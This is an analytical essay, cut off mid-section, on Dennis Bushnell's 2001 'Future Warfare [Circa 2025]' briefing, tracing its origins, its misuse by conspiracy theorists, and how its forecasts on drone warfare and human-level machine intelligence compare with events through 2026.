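# Dennis Bushnell's 2001 NASA briefing on warfare in 2025, and how its forecasts turned out

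## What the briefing was, why it chose 2025 and how it spread

Dennis Bushnell's *Future Strategic Issues/Future Warfare [Circa 2025]* (2001) is a set of 113 slides on how technology would change war over the next 25 years. Bushnell was chief scientist of NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, and he gave the briefing to a defence industry audience in Orlando, Florida, on 14 August 2001. Its subjects range from computing and genetic engineering to submarines, missiles and the American trade deficit. It makes two unusually bold forecasts, that robots would be the normal means of fighting by about 2025 and that machines would by then be as smart and creative as humans. Now that 2025 has passed, most of the forecasts can be checked. How harshly to judge them depends partly on what kind of document this was and how Bushnell chose 2025.

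### The speaker and the occasion

Bushnell's field was fluid dynamics, the study of how air and water flow. He spent 60 years at NASA, the last 28 of them as Langley's chief scientist. He worked on hypersonic flight and drag reduction, according to his obituary in Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The branch he led pioneered "riblets", a drag-reducing technology that sailors later used to win the America's Cup. He retired in June 2023 and died on 20 October 2025, aged 84, according to the family's notice, R. Hayden Smith's *In Loving Memory of Dennis Meyer Bushnell*.

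Neither obituary mentions any research in artificial intelligence, but Bushnell did have wide access. Aerospace America reports that he advised about 90 organisations, including the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and worked with the national security community on future technologies and what they meant for threats and warfare. He also gave some 500 invited lectures, by the magazine's count, so a talk like the one in Orlando was routine for him. The slides reflect his personal interests. In NASA's *Last Stop Before Retirement* (2023), an interview recorded on his final day at the agency, he mentioned decades of consulting for the Navy on submarines, and the slides return to submarines repeatedly. They also cover growing crops in seawater, which Aerospace America lists among his enthusiasms.

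The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), an American trade body, ran the event from 13 to 16 August 2001, as the fourth in a yearly series on testing and training. A notice for the first one, Commerce Business Daily's *1st Annual Symposium and Exhibition Testing and Training* (1998), described the aim as partnership between government, industry and academia, so that the military could test equipment and train people more cheaply. The meetings covered practical subjects, and the programme for the year after Bushnell's talk, NDIA's *5th Annual Testing & Training Symposium & Exhibition* (2002), includes talks on the accuracy of the AC-130 gunship, depleted uranium munitions, and legal and environmental limits to training overseas and at home. Bushnell was one of 22 speakers in 2001. The schedule gave his talk a longer title than the slides have, beginning "Training and Testing for",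 probably because someone had adapted an existing lecture for the event.

### Two versions of the slides

A second set of the slides, undated and less than half as long, also circulates. In this shorter *Future Strategic Issues/Future Warfare [Circa 2025]*, Bushnell calls it the "Readers Digest" version of a two-hour presentation he put together at the request of the Army War College, which educates senior US Army officers. He adds that Bill Stryker of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had written up the talk as the future threat for use in global war games.

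The two versions share much of their wording. The shorter one lacks three things that matter for judging the forecasts: a slide with an assurance that the content is based on existing data, a calculation of the human brain's computing speed, and a slide on human limitations in combat.

The shorter version is probably the earlier of the two, although an abridgement would normally come later. It puts the US trade deficit at $300 billion a year and the computing power available "now" to "soon" at teraflops to petaflops, or a trillion to a thousand trillion calculations a second. The briefing gives higher figures for both, and both were rising at the time. The briefing also lists more sources. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Bushnell may have updated only one of the files, but it is consistent with him using the same deck for years and changing the numbers as he went.

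### Where the year came from

Bushnell gave his reason for choosing 2025 in the shorter version. A new military system, he wrote, takes ten years or more to develop and field, and then stays in the inventory for thirty years or more. Its designers should therefore aim at the middle of its service life, "hence 2025 time period". He did not write out the arithmetic, but a system begun in 2000 would enter service in 2010 and remain until 2040, with 2025 as the midpoint.

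Each of his figures carries a plus sign, so 2025 is the earliest year the rule can give for a programme starting at the time. Another slide uses longer periods, with fifteen or more years to produce a system and forty or more in service, which moves the midpoint to 2035. Even Bushnell did not hold firmly to 2025. On the last slide he asked for a serious vision of warfare in the "then year", his term for the target date, which he gave as about 2030. "Circa" reasonably covers a year or two on either side of 2025, but not the ten-year difference between his own assumptions.

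Defence planners had also settled on 2025 before Bushnell did. In 1996, five years before his Orlando talk, the US Air Force completed a large study called *2025*, which its chief of staff had ordered to find out what the country would need to remain the dominant air and space force. Bushnell names the study among his sources. Officers and consultants wrote speculative papers for it. One of these, Gaudette, Cook and Foley's *A Contrarian View of Strategic Aerospace Warfare* (1996), opens with a disclaimer that the work was produced in the Defense Department's schools and was not official policy.

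Bushnell took the date from the procurement cycle and then asked what the world would look like in that year. His choice did not depend on when any particular technology would mature, so he used the same year for robots, biological weapons, sensors, missiles and thinking machines, which had no reason to arrive together. He made separate arguments about the growth of computing, but he did not use them to choose the year. A forecast that came true in 2032 would have been useful to somebody designing an aircraft in 2001, since the aircraft would still be flying, but it would be wrong about 2025, the year the slides describe.

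### The claimed basis

Near the front of both versions, Bushnell listed the organisations and studies he had done "futures" work for or with. The list has 31 entries in the shorter version and about three dozen in the briefing. They include the CIA, the FBI, the DIA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Research Council, the Australian defence department, several military commands and a handful of earlier studies such as the Air Force's. In the briefing he also said that everything in it was based on existing data and trends, with "no pixie dust".

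The list is good evidence that Bushnell had heard what a large part of the American defence establishment was thinking, but much weaker evidence that what he heard was true, or even that the bodies on the list agreed with him. "For/with" covers anything from a joint study to a lunchtime lecture. Bushnell also did not tie individual claims to sources, so readers can't tell whether the slide on machine intelligence, for example, came from DARPA, a war game or Bushnell himself.

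The three dozen names on the list of sources also don't amount to three dozen independent opinions, because some offices that supplied ideas also helped commission or circulate the talk. The DIA is on the list, and a DIA official wrote up Bushnell's talk as the threat for war games. The Army War College's research institute is on the list too, and the War College had asked for the talk. Bushnell's slides refer to "agreed upon" assumptions about combat in 2025 and state that "all are agreed" that warfare will become more robotic. The sources may well have agreed, but perhaps partly because they read each other's reports.

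The assurance about pixie dust is best read as a promise not to invoke unknown physics, which separates the briefing from science fiction. Technological forecasts usually fail on a different question, whether something that works in a laboratory, or a curve that has risen for forty years, will lead to a product that an army can afford and maintain. Bushnell understood this. In the 2023 interview he told NASA that the benefits of an idea are never bigger than in the first microseconds after one thinks of it. After that, the weight and cost go up and safety becomes a problem. He estimated that a new product had to get past 40 or 50 such real-world issues, and that it took a great many ideas to produce one that did. The slides present ideas before most of these issues had been worked through. They give no probabilities, and there is no surviving record of any caveats Bushnell may have added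 aloud in Orlando.

### Forecast, scenario or plan

Bushnell intended his projections to inform four kinds of preparation: new concepts for fighting wars, decisions on what to buy, "watches and warnings" for the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department's research planning. The opponent throughout is the "Enemy After Next", an imagined adversary later than the current one, which Bushnell declined to name. He wrote that politics can change overnight, so the question was "not Who but WHAT", meaning which capabilities anybody might have by 2025.

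The slides mix forecasts with scenarios, often within a page of each other. A forecast claims that something will happen by some date, while a scenario describes what could happen, to help people think about how they would respond. Both differ from a plan, which sets out what its maker intends to do. Bushnell was forecasting when he wrote that runways, surface ships and crewed aircraft "WILL NOT BE SURVIVABLE", and when he listed machines as smart as humans under "Circa 2025". He was sketching scenarios when he listed biological weapons under the heading of interesting "possibilities", or gave "example" ways of attacking the continental United States. It would be unfair to mark the scenarios as failed forecasts just because nobody carried them out. They can be judged only on whether they became feasible.

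The briefing was the work of one senior scientist, not an institutional NASA forecast. Bushnell's stated aim, on an early slide, was to "incite thought/discussion". The slides contain no plan, tasks or budget, and they end with his complaint that the Pentagon lacked a clear destination, so it was "NOT AT ALL CLEAR" how to get there.

### How a threat briefing became a doomsday document

The Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's document service, put the slides on its website with the other material from the symposium. The surviving PDF dates from December 2001, and the Internet Archive's crawler copied it from that site on 24 December 2003. In February 2014 a user called LibertyAndTruth uploaded the briefing to the Archive as a separate item, with a careful note on its provenance and subject tags that included "flesh-eating robots", "brain chips" and "torture". That copy has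 had about 92,000 views. Other copies lost their context. Foresight for Development, an African library of futures research, catalogued the slides as Bushnell (2011), *Future Warfare [Circa 2025]*, a date ten years too late, which makes Bushnell appear to have been looking 14 years ahead instead of 24.

By then the slides had reached a second audience. In June 2013 Deborah Tavares, an American activist, gave an interview at Conspiracy Con, a California convention, holding a spiral-bound printout of the slides titled "The Future Is Now!" She presented it as a NASA war document, a plan to attack the world and phase out human beings by 2025. The interview went up on YouTube that July, and a short clip was circulating on Instagram in June 2021.

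Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, traced the clip that month. It found that the title page appeared to be Tavares's own addition, and it found no proof that NASA had ever published the slides on its website. The archived copy came from the Defense Department's site, where the symposium schedule posted with it made the purpose of the talk clear. Bushnell had listed organisations to lend his forecasts authority, but Tavares mistook them for "the agencies involved" in a conspiracy.

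Her mistake is understandable at first, because without the accompanying lecture, a slide about putting a two-part biological agent into a nation's food supply does not show who is attacking whom. The briefing presents this as something an enemy might do to the United States, and the surrounding slides are about how exposed the country would be. Someone who takes the slide for a plan could think the United States government intends to poison people. But that reading leaves unclear why the plotters would post their plan online. Tavares said this was because the Illuminati always announce what they are going to do.

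The story came back as the target year approached. In 2024 a website called The People's Voice claimed that official NASA documents confirmed plans for a mass extinction in 2025. AAP FactCheck, part of the Australian Associated Press, examined the article, and McManagan (2024), in *NASA mass extinction claims are utter gibberish*, reported that it included a picture of a slide headed "depopulation plans for 2025". No such slide exists among the 113, and the garbled lettering at the top suggested that an AI image generator had made it. (McManagan makes a small slip of his own in calling Bushnell NASA's chief scientist, when his post was at Langley.)

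A NASA spokesperson correctly told McManagan that the briefing "is not a planning document" and does not represent any current or future plans of the agency. The spokesperson also said the session asked the audience to "imagine" what defence technologies might exist in 2025, based on the trends of the day. That slightly understates how seriously Bushnell meant the slides, since he offered them as inputs to decisions about which weapons to buy and called some of their contents "givens".

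## The forecast that robots would do most of the fighting

Bushnell based his forecast of robotic war on an argument about cost. Cheap commercial electronics make weapons accurate. An accurate weapon needs less explosive, so munitions shrink, and so can the vehicles that carry them. Removing the crew makes those vehicles even smaller and cheaper. Eventually almost any state or armed group can afford enough of them to be a serious enemy.

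### Why robots would be cheaper

A more accurate weapon can be smaller because the explosive charge needed to do a given amount of blast damage grows roughly with the cube of the distance to the target. A weapon that lands half as far from the target needs about an eighth of the charge, and one that flies through an open hatch needs very little.

The saving from removing the crew is just as direct, because a crewed vehicle has to carry protection for the people inside and usually has to bring them home. According to GovExec's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), the US Army's head of weapons buying, Paul Hoeper, already thought shedding the tons of armour around soldiers was the quickest way to make the Army light enough to reach a distant war early.

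Bushnell was blunter, describing people on his slide about human limitations as large, heavy and slow, and in need of an enormous supply effort. He expected the human contribution to combat to keep falling because machines were improving every year and people were not. He left out what people do well. Philip Condit, then head of Boeing, told National Journal, the magazine that conducted the article's interviews, that the human is "a very adaptable system", and he wondered whether uncrewed vehicles could tell one target from another as reliably.

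The slides gave little evidence for such a large conclusion. Bushnell pointed to long-distance drone flights in 1998 and 2001 and to the 50 countries that already had drones. The famous flights of those years were by the Aerosonde, a 13-kilogram aircraft that crossed the Atlantic on less than two gallons of fuel, and the much larger Global Hawk, which flew non-stop from California to Australia. They showed that an aircraft could fly very long distances without a pilot on board, but neither aircraft was carrying weapons, and nobody was trying to jam them or shoot them down. Most of the drones in those 50 countries were for reconnaissance.

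Bushnell's price forecast was more specific, and it has held up well. He thought the price of a cruise missile might fall to between $10,000 and $25,000, when an American Tomahawk cost well over half a million. His range is about $18,000 to $46,000 in 2025 money. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Iranian-designed Shahed, a long-range attack drone. Most estimates of its cost are between $20,000 and $50,000. The Shahed is slow and carries a much smaller warhead than a Tomahawk, but like a cruise missile, it flies hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target and explodes there.

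### Whether robots became the norm

"Robotics the norm" could mean that robots do most of the killing, that armies consist mostly of robots, or that robots fight without people directing them. The first reading is the fairest to score, because Bushnell's argument was about which weapons would be effective and affordable. The best test is the war in Ukraine, the largest between well-equipped armies since his 2001 briefing.

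On that reading, Bushnell was right. Ukraine's defence ministry reported on 27 October 2026 that Ukrainian drones had killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The Ukrainian General Staff put Russian losses in September alone at 46,230 killed or irrecoverably wounded, 32,739 of them (about 70%) by drones. ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news agency, gives the same total for the year in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026).

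These are one side's figures for its enemy's losses. The ministry says it has video of every drone hit and that a government body checks the footage, which is better evidence than armies usually offer. But units can exchange points for verified hits for more drones and equipment, so they have a reason to film and claim as many hits as they can. Artillery crews rarely have comparable footage, which may inflate the drones' share. Even if the true share were 55%, drones would still cause most of the losses.

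*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. Fedorov was counting strikes, many of which hit equipment or nobody at all, so his figure doesn't contradict the 70%. Russian military bloggers give a cruder measure, estimating that a soldier who reaches certain parts of the front survives for an average of 20 to 35 minutes, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*.

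Price explains much of this. The typical weapon is a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using its onboard camera. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025 for around $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each. At that price, an army can afford to use several against one enemy soldier. Bushnell was right that low prices would favor such weapons, but he didn't foresee how low prices would go. His cheapest cruise missile cost more than a dozen of these drones combined.

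The forecast does worse on the other readings. Infantry still hold the trenches in Ukraine, and nearly every drone has a pilot and other people to arm and repair it. Ground robots mostly carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. They sometimes fight. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and aerial drones. But Fedorov was still calling for an "Army of Robots" in September 2026, which suggests Ukraine did not yet have one.

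Elsewhere, reliance on drones has varied. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour in 2020. In Sudan, a paramilitary force sent drones against the government's wartime capital, Port Sudan, in May 2025, which is close to what Bushnell meant when he said almost anybody could become a serious enemy. In Gaza, however, crewed Israeli jets dropped most of the bombs. The United States has thousands of drones but has not reorganised its forces around them. In July 2026, DroneLife (2026) described a House defence bill as an attempt to make uncrewed systems a routine part of operations, with provisions on training, doctrine and logistics, which suggests that they were not yet routine.

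### The targets that were supposed to be doomed

Bushnell wrote that crewed aircraft, crewed ground vehicles, surface ships, runways and ports would not be able to survive. He gave no exceptions, so under a strict reading, a single surviving aircraft carrier would make the forecast false. A more informative test is how far each target has stopped being usable against an enemy with modern weapons.

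Ground vehicles come closest to his description. By September 2026, the "kill zone" in Ukraine, where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves, had reached 20 kilometres, according to a Ukrainian military spokesman whom Rushton cites. Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because much cheaper drones would spot and hit them on the way. Armies still use tanks further back, but tanks have lost most of their purpose if they can't join an attack.

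A ship's ability to survive drones and missiles seems to depend on good defences and room to move. Ukraine, with almost no navy, sank three Russian warships with remotely operated explosive boats in February and March 2024. Together with missile attacks, including the one that sank the cruiser *Moskva* in 2022, the boats drove most of the Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to ports further east. In the Red Sea, American destroyers spent more than a year under drone and missile attack from Yemen's Houthi movement without being hit, but several merchant ships there sank.

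Ports and runways proved tougher than Bushnell expected. Odesa kept exporting grain through years of bombardment, and airfields in Ukraine and Russia kept working because crews can fill a crater in hours. Parked aircraft have been more vulnerable, which makes a working runway less useful. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service released 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials put the number nearer 20, with about ten destroyed. Several were long-range bombers that Russia no longer builds.

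The forecast was most clearly wrong about crewed aircraft. Both sides in Ukraine still fly them, though mostly over their own territory, mainly because of surface-to-air missiles. In June 2025 Israeli pilots bombed Iran for twelve days, and Israel reported losing no crewed aircraft. During the same campaign, seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on buried nuclear sites, and no drone in service could have carried one of those bombs.

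Some defenders of crewed air power argue that drones dominate in Ukraine because neither side controls the sky. They say an air force that did could end the stalemate by bombing the drone factories, depots and pilots' shelters. Israel also intercepted nearly all of the roughly one thousand drones that Iran launched at it, so Iran's cheap fleet did little to help it once it had lost control of the air.

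Iran's air defences were old, and Israel did not beat them with crewed aircraft alone. Its agents had smuggled small drones into Iran and used them to knock out defences and missile launchers as the jets arrived. Crewed aircraft can also be attacked at their bases, as Russia's were that same month. Neither war shows what would happen between two countries that both had modern air forces and millions of drones. But the twelve days over Iran are enough to judge the forecast, because they show that crewed aircraft were surviving in 2025 and still deciding the outcome against some enemies.

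Bushnell was pessimistic about targets because he thought defence against such weapons was not doable. The latest figures partly support him. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* that Ukraine now shoots down 80% of these drones, which are faster and harder to hit than the propeller kind. Mykhailo Drapatyi, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, told reporters that the remaining 20% was still "a bloody awful situation". Out of every 500 launched, 100 get through, and that number will double if Russia doubles its production and the defence doesn't improve. But defence is far from hopeless, especially since some of Ukraine's interceptors are themselves drones costing a few thousand dollars. Bushnell missed that low costs could help defenders as well.

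### Whether war became autonomous

The boldest version of the forecast is that war itself would become autonomous. This would be false as a prediction, but Bushnell put a question mark after it, which makes it a suggestion.

Most of the drones in Ukraine are remotely operated. A pilot watches the video, picks the target and steers until impact. Both armies have responded to jamming in two ways. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre, which keeps the pilot in control over a link that nobody can jam. With others, the pilot still chooses the target, but software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres and completes the attack even if the signal drops.

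An autonomous weapon, in the sense used here, makes that choice itself once someone has switched it on. Such weapons existed well before the briefing. Van Joolen (2000), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on the Battlefields of 2020?*, cites the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without human intervention. This works because a supersonic missile heading for a ship is easy to recognize, and it is necessary because the missile arrives too fast for people to discuss a response. Picking out a soldier in a village is much harder. Developers have tested drones that search for targets on their own, and both armies have probably used some, but neither publishes a count of attacks made without an operator's choice. The available accounts suggest that such attacks are a small share of the total.

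American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. These rules slow the introduction of autonomous weapons, but the technical difficulty of telling targets apart has probably done more to keep pilots in charge.

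### What others were forecasting

Others also expected military robots. In the 1990s, American strategists were arguing over a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), the idea that information technology was about to transform war. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) discusses today's drones in light of that debate. The Air Force's *2025* study, which Bushnell listed as a source, predicted that people would move from the cockpit to operations centres. One of its papers proposed an armed stealth drone that could loiter over enemy territory.

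In 2000 John Warner, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed that a third of deep-strike aircraft be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. He told National Journal, in the article that GovExec carried, that after a war in Kosovo with no American combat deaths, the country would never again accept casualties on the scale of Korea or Vietnam. Congress made the goal law that October in the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000). Warner's committee had added $246 million to speed up the work.

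The military missed both dates by a wide margin. In 2010 the deep-strike fleet still consisted of crewed bombers and fighters. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reported that Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, admitted the ground target had been "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. Years later the Army's chief of staff was still telling senators that the service was "aggressively pursuing" uncrewed ground vehicles, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. *senators love robots* (2006), a post on Military.com, recalls that nobody expected the goal to be met literally. Warner described it as firing a shotgun into the air to get attention.

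Another official forecast was also too early. A 2005 Pentagon strategy showed drones starting to take over the work of F-15 and F-16 fighters between 2020 and 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?* In 2025 the Air Force was only beginning to fly prototypes of drones meant to accompany its fighters.

The targets were missed partly because they were set for the wrong kind of robot. Warner wanted uncrewed bombers and tanks, designed from scratch by the usual defence companies. Condit warned at the time that the hard part would be paying for them in quantity alongside three new fighter programmes, rather than developing them. The drones that changed the war in Ukraine did not replace existing vehicles and were developed largely from consumer electronics. This was closer to Bushnell's reasoning that robots would win by being small and numerous.

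Van Joolen, a Navy commander studying at the Army War College, the institution that asked Bushnell for his talk, came closer still. In April 2000 he wrote that long-range precision weapons would make the opening phase of a campaign too dangerous for people, so groups of robots the size of birds, rodents or fish would go in first. They would be cheap and disposable, "designed with attrition in mind", with many parts from the civilian market, and would not need to be as intelligent as humans. Those predictions look accurate now. But he also expected each group to coordinate itself under a smarter lead robot and to carry on when communications failed, and armies are still working on this in 2026.

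Bushnell's forecast is best compared with that of a sceptic, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In 2000 O'Hanlon rated 29 military technologies by how much he expected them to change by 2020. He reserved his top grade, "revolutionary", for advances that would let armies do important things they could not attempt before, and gave it only to computer hardware and software. Robotics got the middle grade, "high". In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) reviewed his forecasts and raised robotics to "revolutionary".

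He gave two reasons for the miss. He had examined technologies one at a time, so he underrated what would happen when small, cheap processors went into everything else. He also had not foreseen how quickly armies would adapt once the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it a matter of life or death. Bushnell avoided the first mistake, because his whole argument was about how cheap electronics would combine with other things. But he did not explain when armies would change, and both the American and Ukrainian drone programmes grew fastest under the pressure of war.

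Even after regrading robotics, O'Hanlon thought that drones filled important niches but had generally not displaced older systems. That fairly described American forces in 2018, when the Pentagon had some 20,000 uncrewed vehicles, according to O'Hanlon's *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*. It no longer describes the front in Ukraine, where drones have taken over much of the work of tanks. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* argues that drones have transformed that battlefield through evolution rather than revolution, and that technology alone is unlikely to produce the victories a revolution would require. The war so far supports at least the second point, since millions of drones have not yet won it for either side.

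## The forecast that machines would be as smart as humans

Bushnell's argument for cheap robots did not require them to be clever, and most of the drones in Ukraine rely on a pilot's judgement. His forecast that machines would be as smart as humans therefore needed separate support. He put it first on the slide headed "Circa 2025", ahead of robots as the norm, and supported it mostly with an estimate of how soon computers would be as fast as a brain.

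### How fast computers would become

In the briefing, Bushnell estimated the brain's speed by multiplying its 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second at each one. That gives 20 million billion, or 2 × 10^16, calculations a second. He put the fastest computers at 10^13 in 2001 and expected them to reach 10^14 by 2004 and the brain's speed by 2010. He expected a PC to match the brain's speed by 2025.

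Going from 10^13 to 2 × 10^16 is a 2,000-fold gain, or about eleven doublings. Over nine years, that means one doubling every ten months, while the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Supercomputer builders were also putting more chips into each machine, so the predicted pace was more plausible than this comparison suggests.

The TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, makes the forecast easy to check. The ranking is based on how fast each machine solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits.

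| Speed forecast (calculations a second) | Bushnell's date | Fastest machine on TOP500 that year | First list with a machine that fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2001 | ASCI White, 7.2 × 10^12 | June 2002 |
| 10^14 | 2004 | Blue Gene/L, 7.1 × 10^13 | June 2005 |
| 2 × 10^16 | 2010 | Tianhe-1A, 2.6 × 10^15 | June 2013 |

The first figure was fair, since ASCI White had a theoretical peak of 1.2 × 10^13 operations per second. The forecast for 2010 was too high by a factor of eight, but the fastest machines reached the forecast speed less than three years later, which is a good result for a forecast of 2,000-fold growth.

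Whether a PC reached Bushnell's target of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by 2025 depends on how precisely it has to calculate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest graphics card on sale for home computers that year, performs about 1.6 trillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, less than a ten-thousandth of the target. On 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, Nvidia rates the card at 3.4 × 10^15, about a sixth of the target, and that rating assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic. In March 2025 Nvidia also announced a desktop workstation, the DGX Station, whose 4-bit rating equals the target, but the machine is meant for laboratories and companies.

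The 4-bit figures are relevant because neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples, can run well at that precision. Brains may not be much more precise. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of connections in a rat's hippocampus that each connection stores about 4.7 bits.

The speed of the brain is far less certain. Two hundred firings a second is near the maximum for many neurons, and most fire much less often. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, scaled up from the retina and got 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain, 200 times less than Bushnell's figure. Joseph Carlsmith gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that imitating the brain's actual wiring would take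 10^18 for a fairly simple simulation and 10^22 for a more detailed one. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in 2005, but no human-level machine appeared.

### From speed to intelligence

Bushnell never explained why a computer as fast as a brain would be as smart as one. He came closest in the shorter version of the slides, where he wrote that a thousandfold improvement in computing "provides 'better than Human' capabilities". His confidence also varied from slide to slide. He listed "Exceptional AI" among the "givens" for the near future, but elsewhere put a question mark after "Beyond Human AI".

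The arithmetic almost certainly came from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on the future of computing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied the same 100 trillion connections by the same 200 calculations. He also gave the same dates as Bushnell, expecting a supercomputer to match the result by about 2010 and an ordinary $1,000 PC to do so in 2025, or in 2020 with chips designed for neural networks.

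But Kurzweil gave the software a later date, 2029. He repeated that date in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), where he called processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence and said the software was more important. In *The Virtual Thomas Edison* (2000), an essay for Time published nine months before the Orlando talk, he had already warned that raw capacity would not automatically produce intelligence. In an interview for Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was "more controversial". Bushnell adopted the hardware forecast and concluded from it that machines would be as smart as humans.

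Bushnell's later writing suggests that he thought slow hardware was the main obstacle to machine intelligence. In *Emerging Impacts of the IT Revolution upon Technology, Aerospace, and Society* (2015), he blamed the field's slow progress on "decades of inadequate machine capability" and a detour into expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Nothing in the slides supports the more charitable reading that he allowed the 15 years between 2010 and 2025 for writing the software.

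He was partly right about that. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks did not beat other methods at recognising photographs until 2012, when a team in Toronto trained a large one on two graphics cards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A computer running at the speed Bushnell gave for the human brain would need about 30 years to do that many, roughly the time it takes to raise and educate a scientist. The match is partly luck, because the brain figure is so uncertain. Still, someone who looked only at hardware would have correctly expected something important to happen in the 2020s.

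### The two "best bets"

Bushnell named two ways of getting the software. One was the "Creativity Machine" of Stephen Thaler, a physicist in Missouri who patented it in 1997. Thaler first trained a neural network on examples of something, such as tunes or product designs. He then cut off its normal input and disturbed its connections at random. A small disturbance made the network reproduce its examples, a large one made it produce noise, and one in between made it produce new things that resembled the examples. A second network, trained to recognise quality, picked out the best. Thaler credited the method with helping to design a toothbrush.

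The other bet was a mixture of rules and learning, which Bushnell took from Moravec. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec described four generations of robots, about ten years apart. The second would learn from reward and punishment. The fourth, which he expected in about 2040, would add programs for logical reasoning and be the first with human-level intelligence. So neither Kurzweil nor Moravec, the two forecasters whose ideas Bushnell used, expected human-level machines by 2025.

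The progress came from much larger networks trained on a much broader range of material. Developers train a single network to predict the next word across a large share of everything people have written, then train it further by rewarding good answers to problems. Each of Thaler's networks covered one subject, so one trained on toothbrushes could not have been used for theorems, and his second network could judge only what someone had trained it to judge. Moravec's separate reasoning programs also proved unnecessary, because the large networks learned to reason in words.

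Thaler's idea of having one system propose answers and another evaluate them has lasted better than his machine. Developers still work this way, and in mathematics the second system can be a program that checks every step of a proof. There is little sign that they got the idea from Thaler. Bushnell was right to see promise in it, but he was wrong to think the creative part was nearly finished. Kurzweil used similar techniques in his own inventions and wrote in the Time essay that they felt like "just another set of yet more powerful tools".

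### What Bushnell wrote later

Bushnell kept writing about AI until the year he retired, and he continued to favor both copying the brain and Thaler's work. In 2015 he said that the fastest computer, a Chinese machine running at over 30 petaflops (3 × 10^16 operations per second), was "essentially matching" the speed of the brain. He called deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, extremely useful. But he reported that many people expected human-level intelligence to come from slicing the brain very thinly and reproducing it in silicon.

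In June 2018, Bushnell wrote in AAI Foresight's *Emerging Technologies and Their Implications* that the large brain projects were projected to produce "replicants" of the human brain in "another decade or so", or around 2028. This now looks very unlikely. The European Union's Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a working copy of a brain. The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain.

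Bushnell's opinion of Thaler hardly changed. In 2018 he called Thaler's system "extant machine creativity" and said that people who expected humans to stay more creative than machines were probably wrong. Bushnell (2019), in *Frontier Technologies and the Human Future*, credited Thaler with having "shown the way".

In *Disruptive Technologies and Their Putative Impacts Upon Society and Aerospace* (2020), Bushnell judged the fastest computers to be considerably faster than a brain. By his 2001 figure for the brain, they were more than 20 times faster. Yet he described AI's future level only as "near/at/beyond (?) human" and gave no year for it, which suggests he did not think speed alone was enough. In *Tech-Related Futures and Their Impacts Upon Major Societal Issues*, he called AI smarter than humans "definitely a work in progress" and noted that some people thought it would never happen.

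Bushnell sounded more worried by July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Societal Futures*, he ranked artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, with solar storms and climate change as the most worrying problems of the near future, but he thought the other two had solutions. He also wrote that AI could now "ideate/create", which was half of his 2001 forecast. He gave no new date for the other half and did not revisit the old date.

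### Where machines stood at the end of 2025

"As creative/smart as humans" could mean that a machine does as well as an ordinary person on tests of intelligence and creativity, or that it could replace a competent person in most mental work. Bushnell probably meant something closer to replacement, since he expected machines to take over from people in war and referred elsewhere in the slides to AI "better than human".

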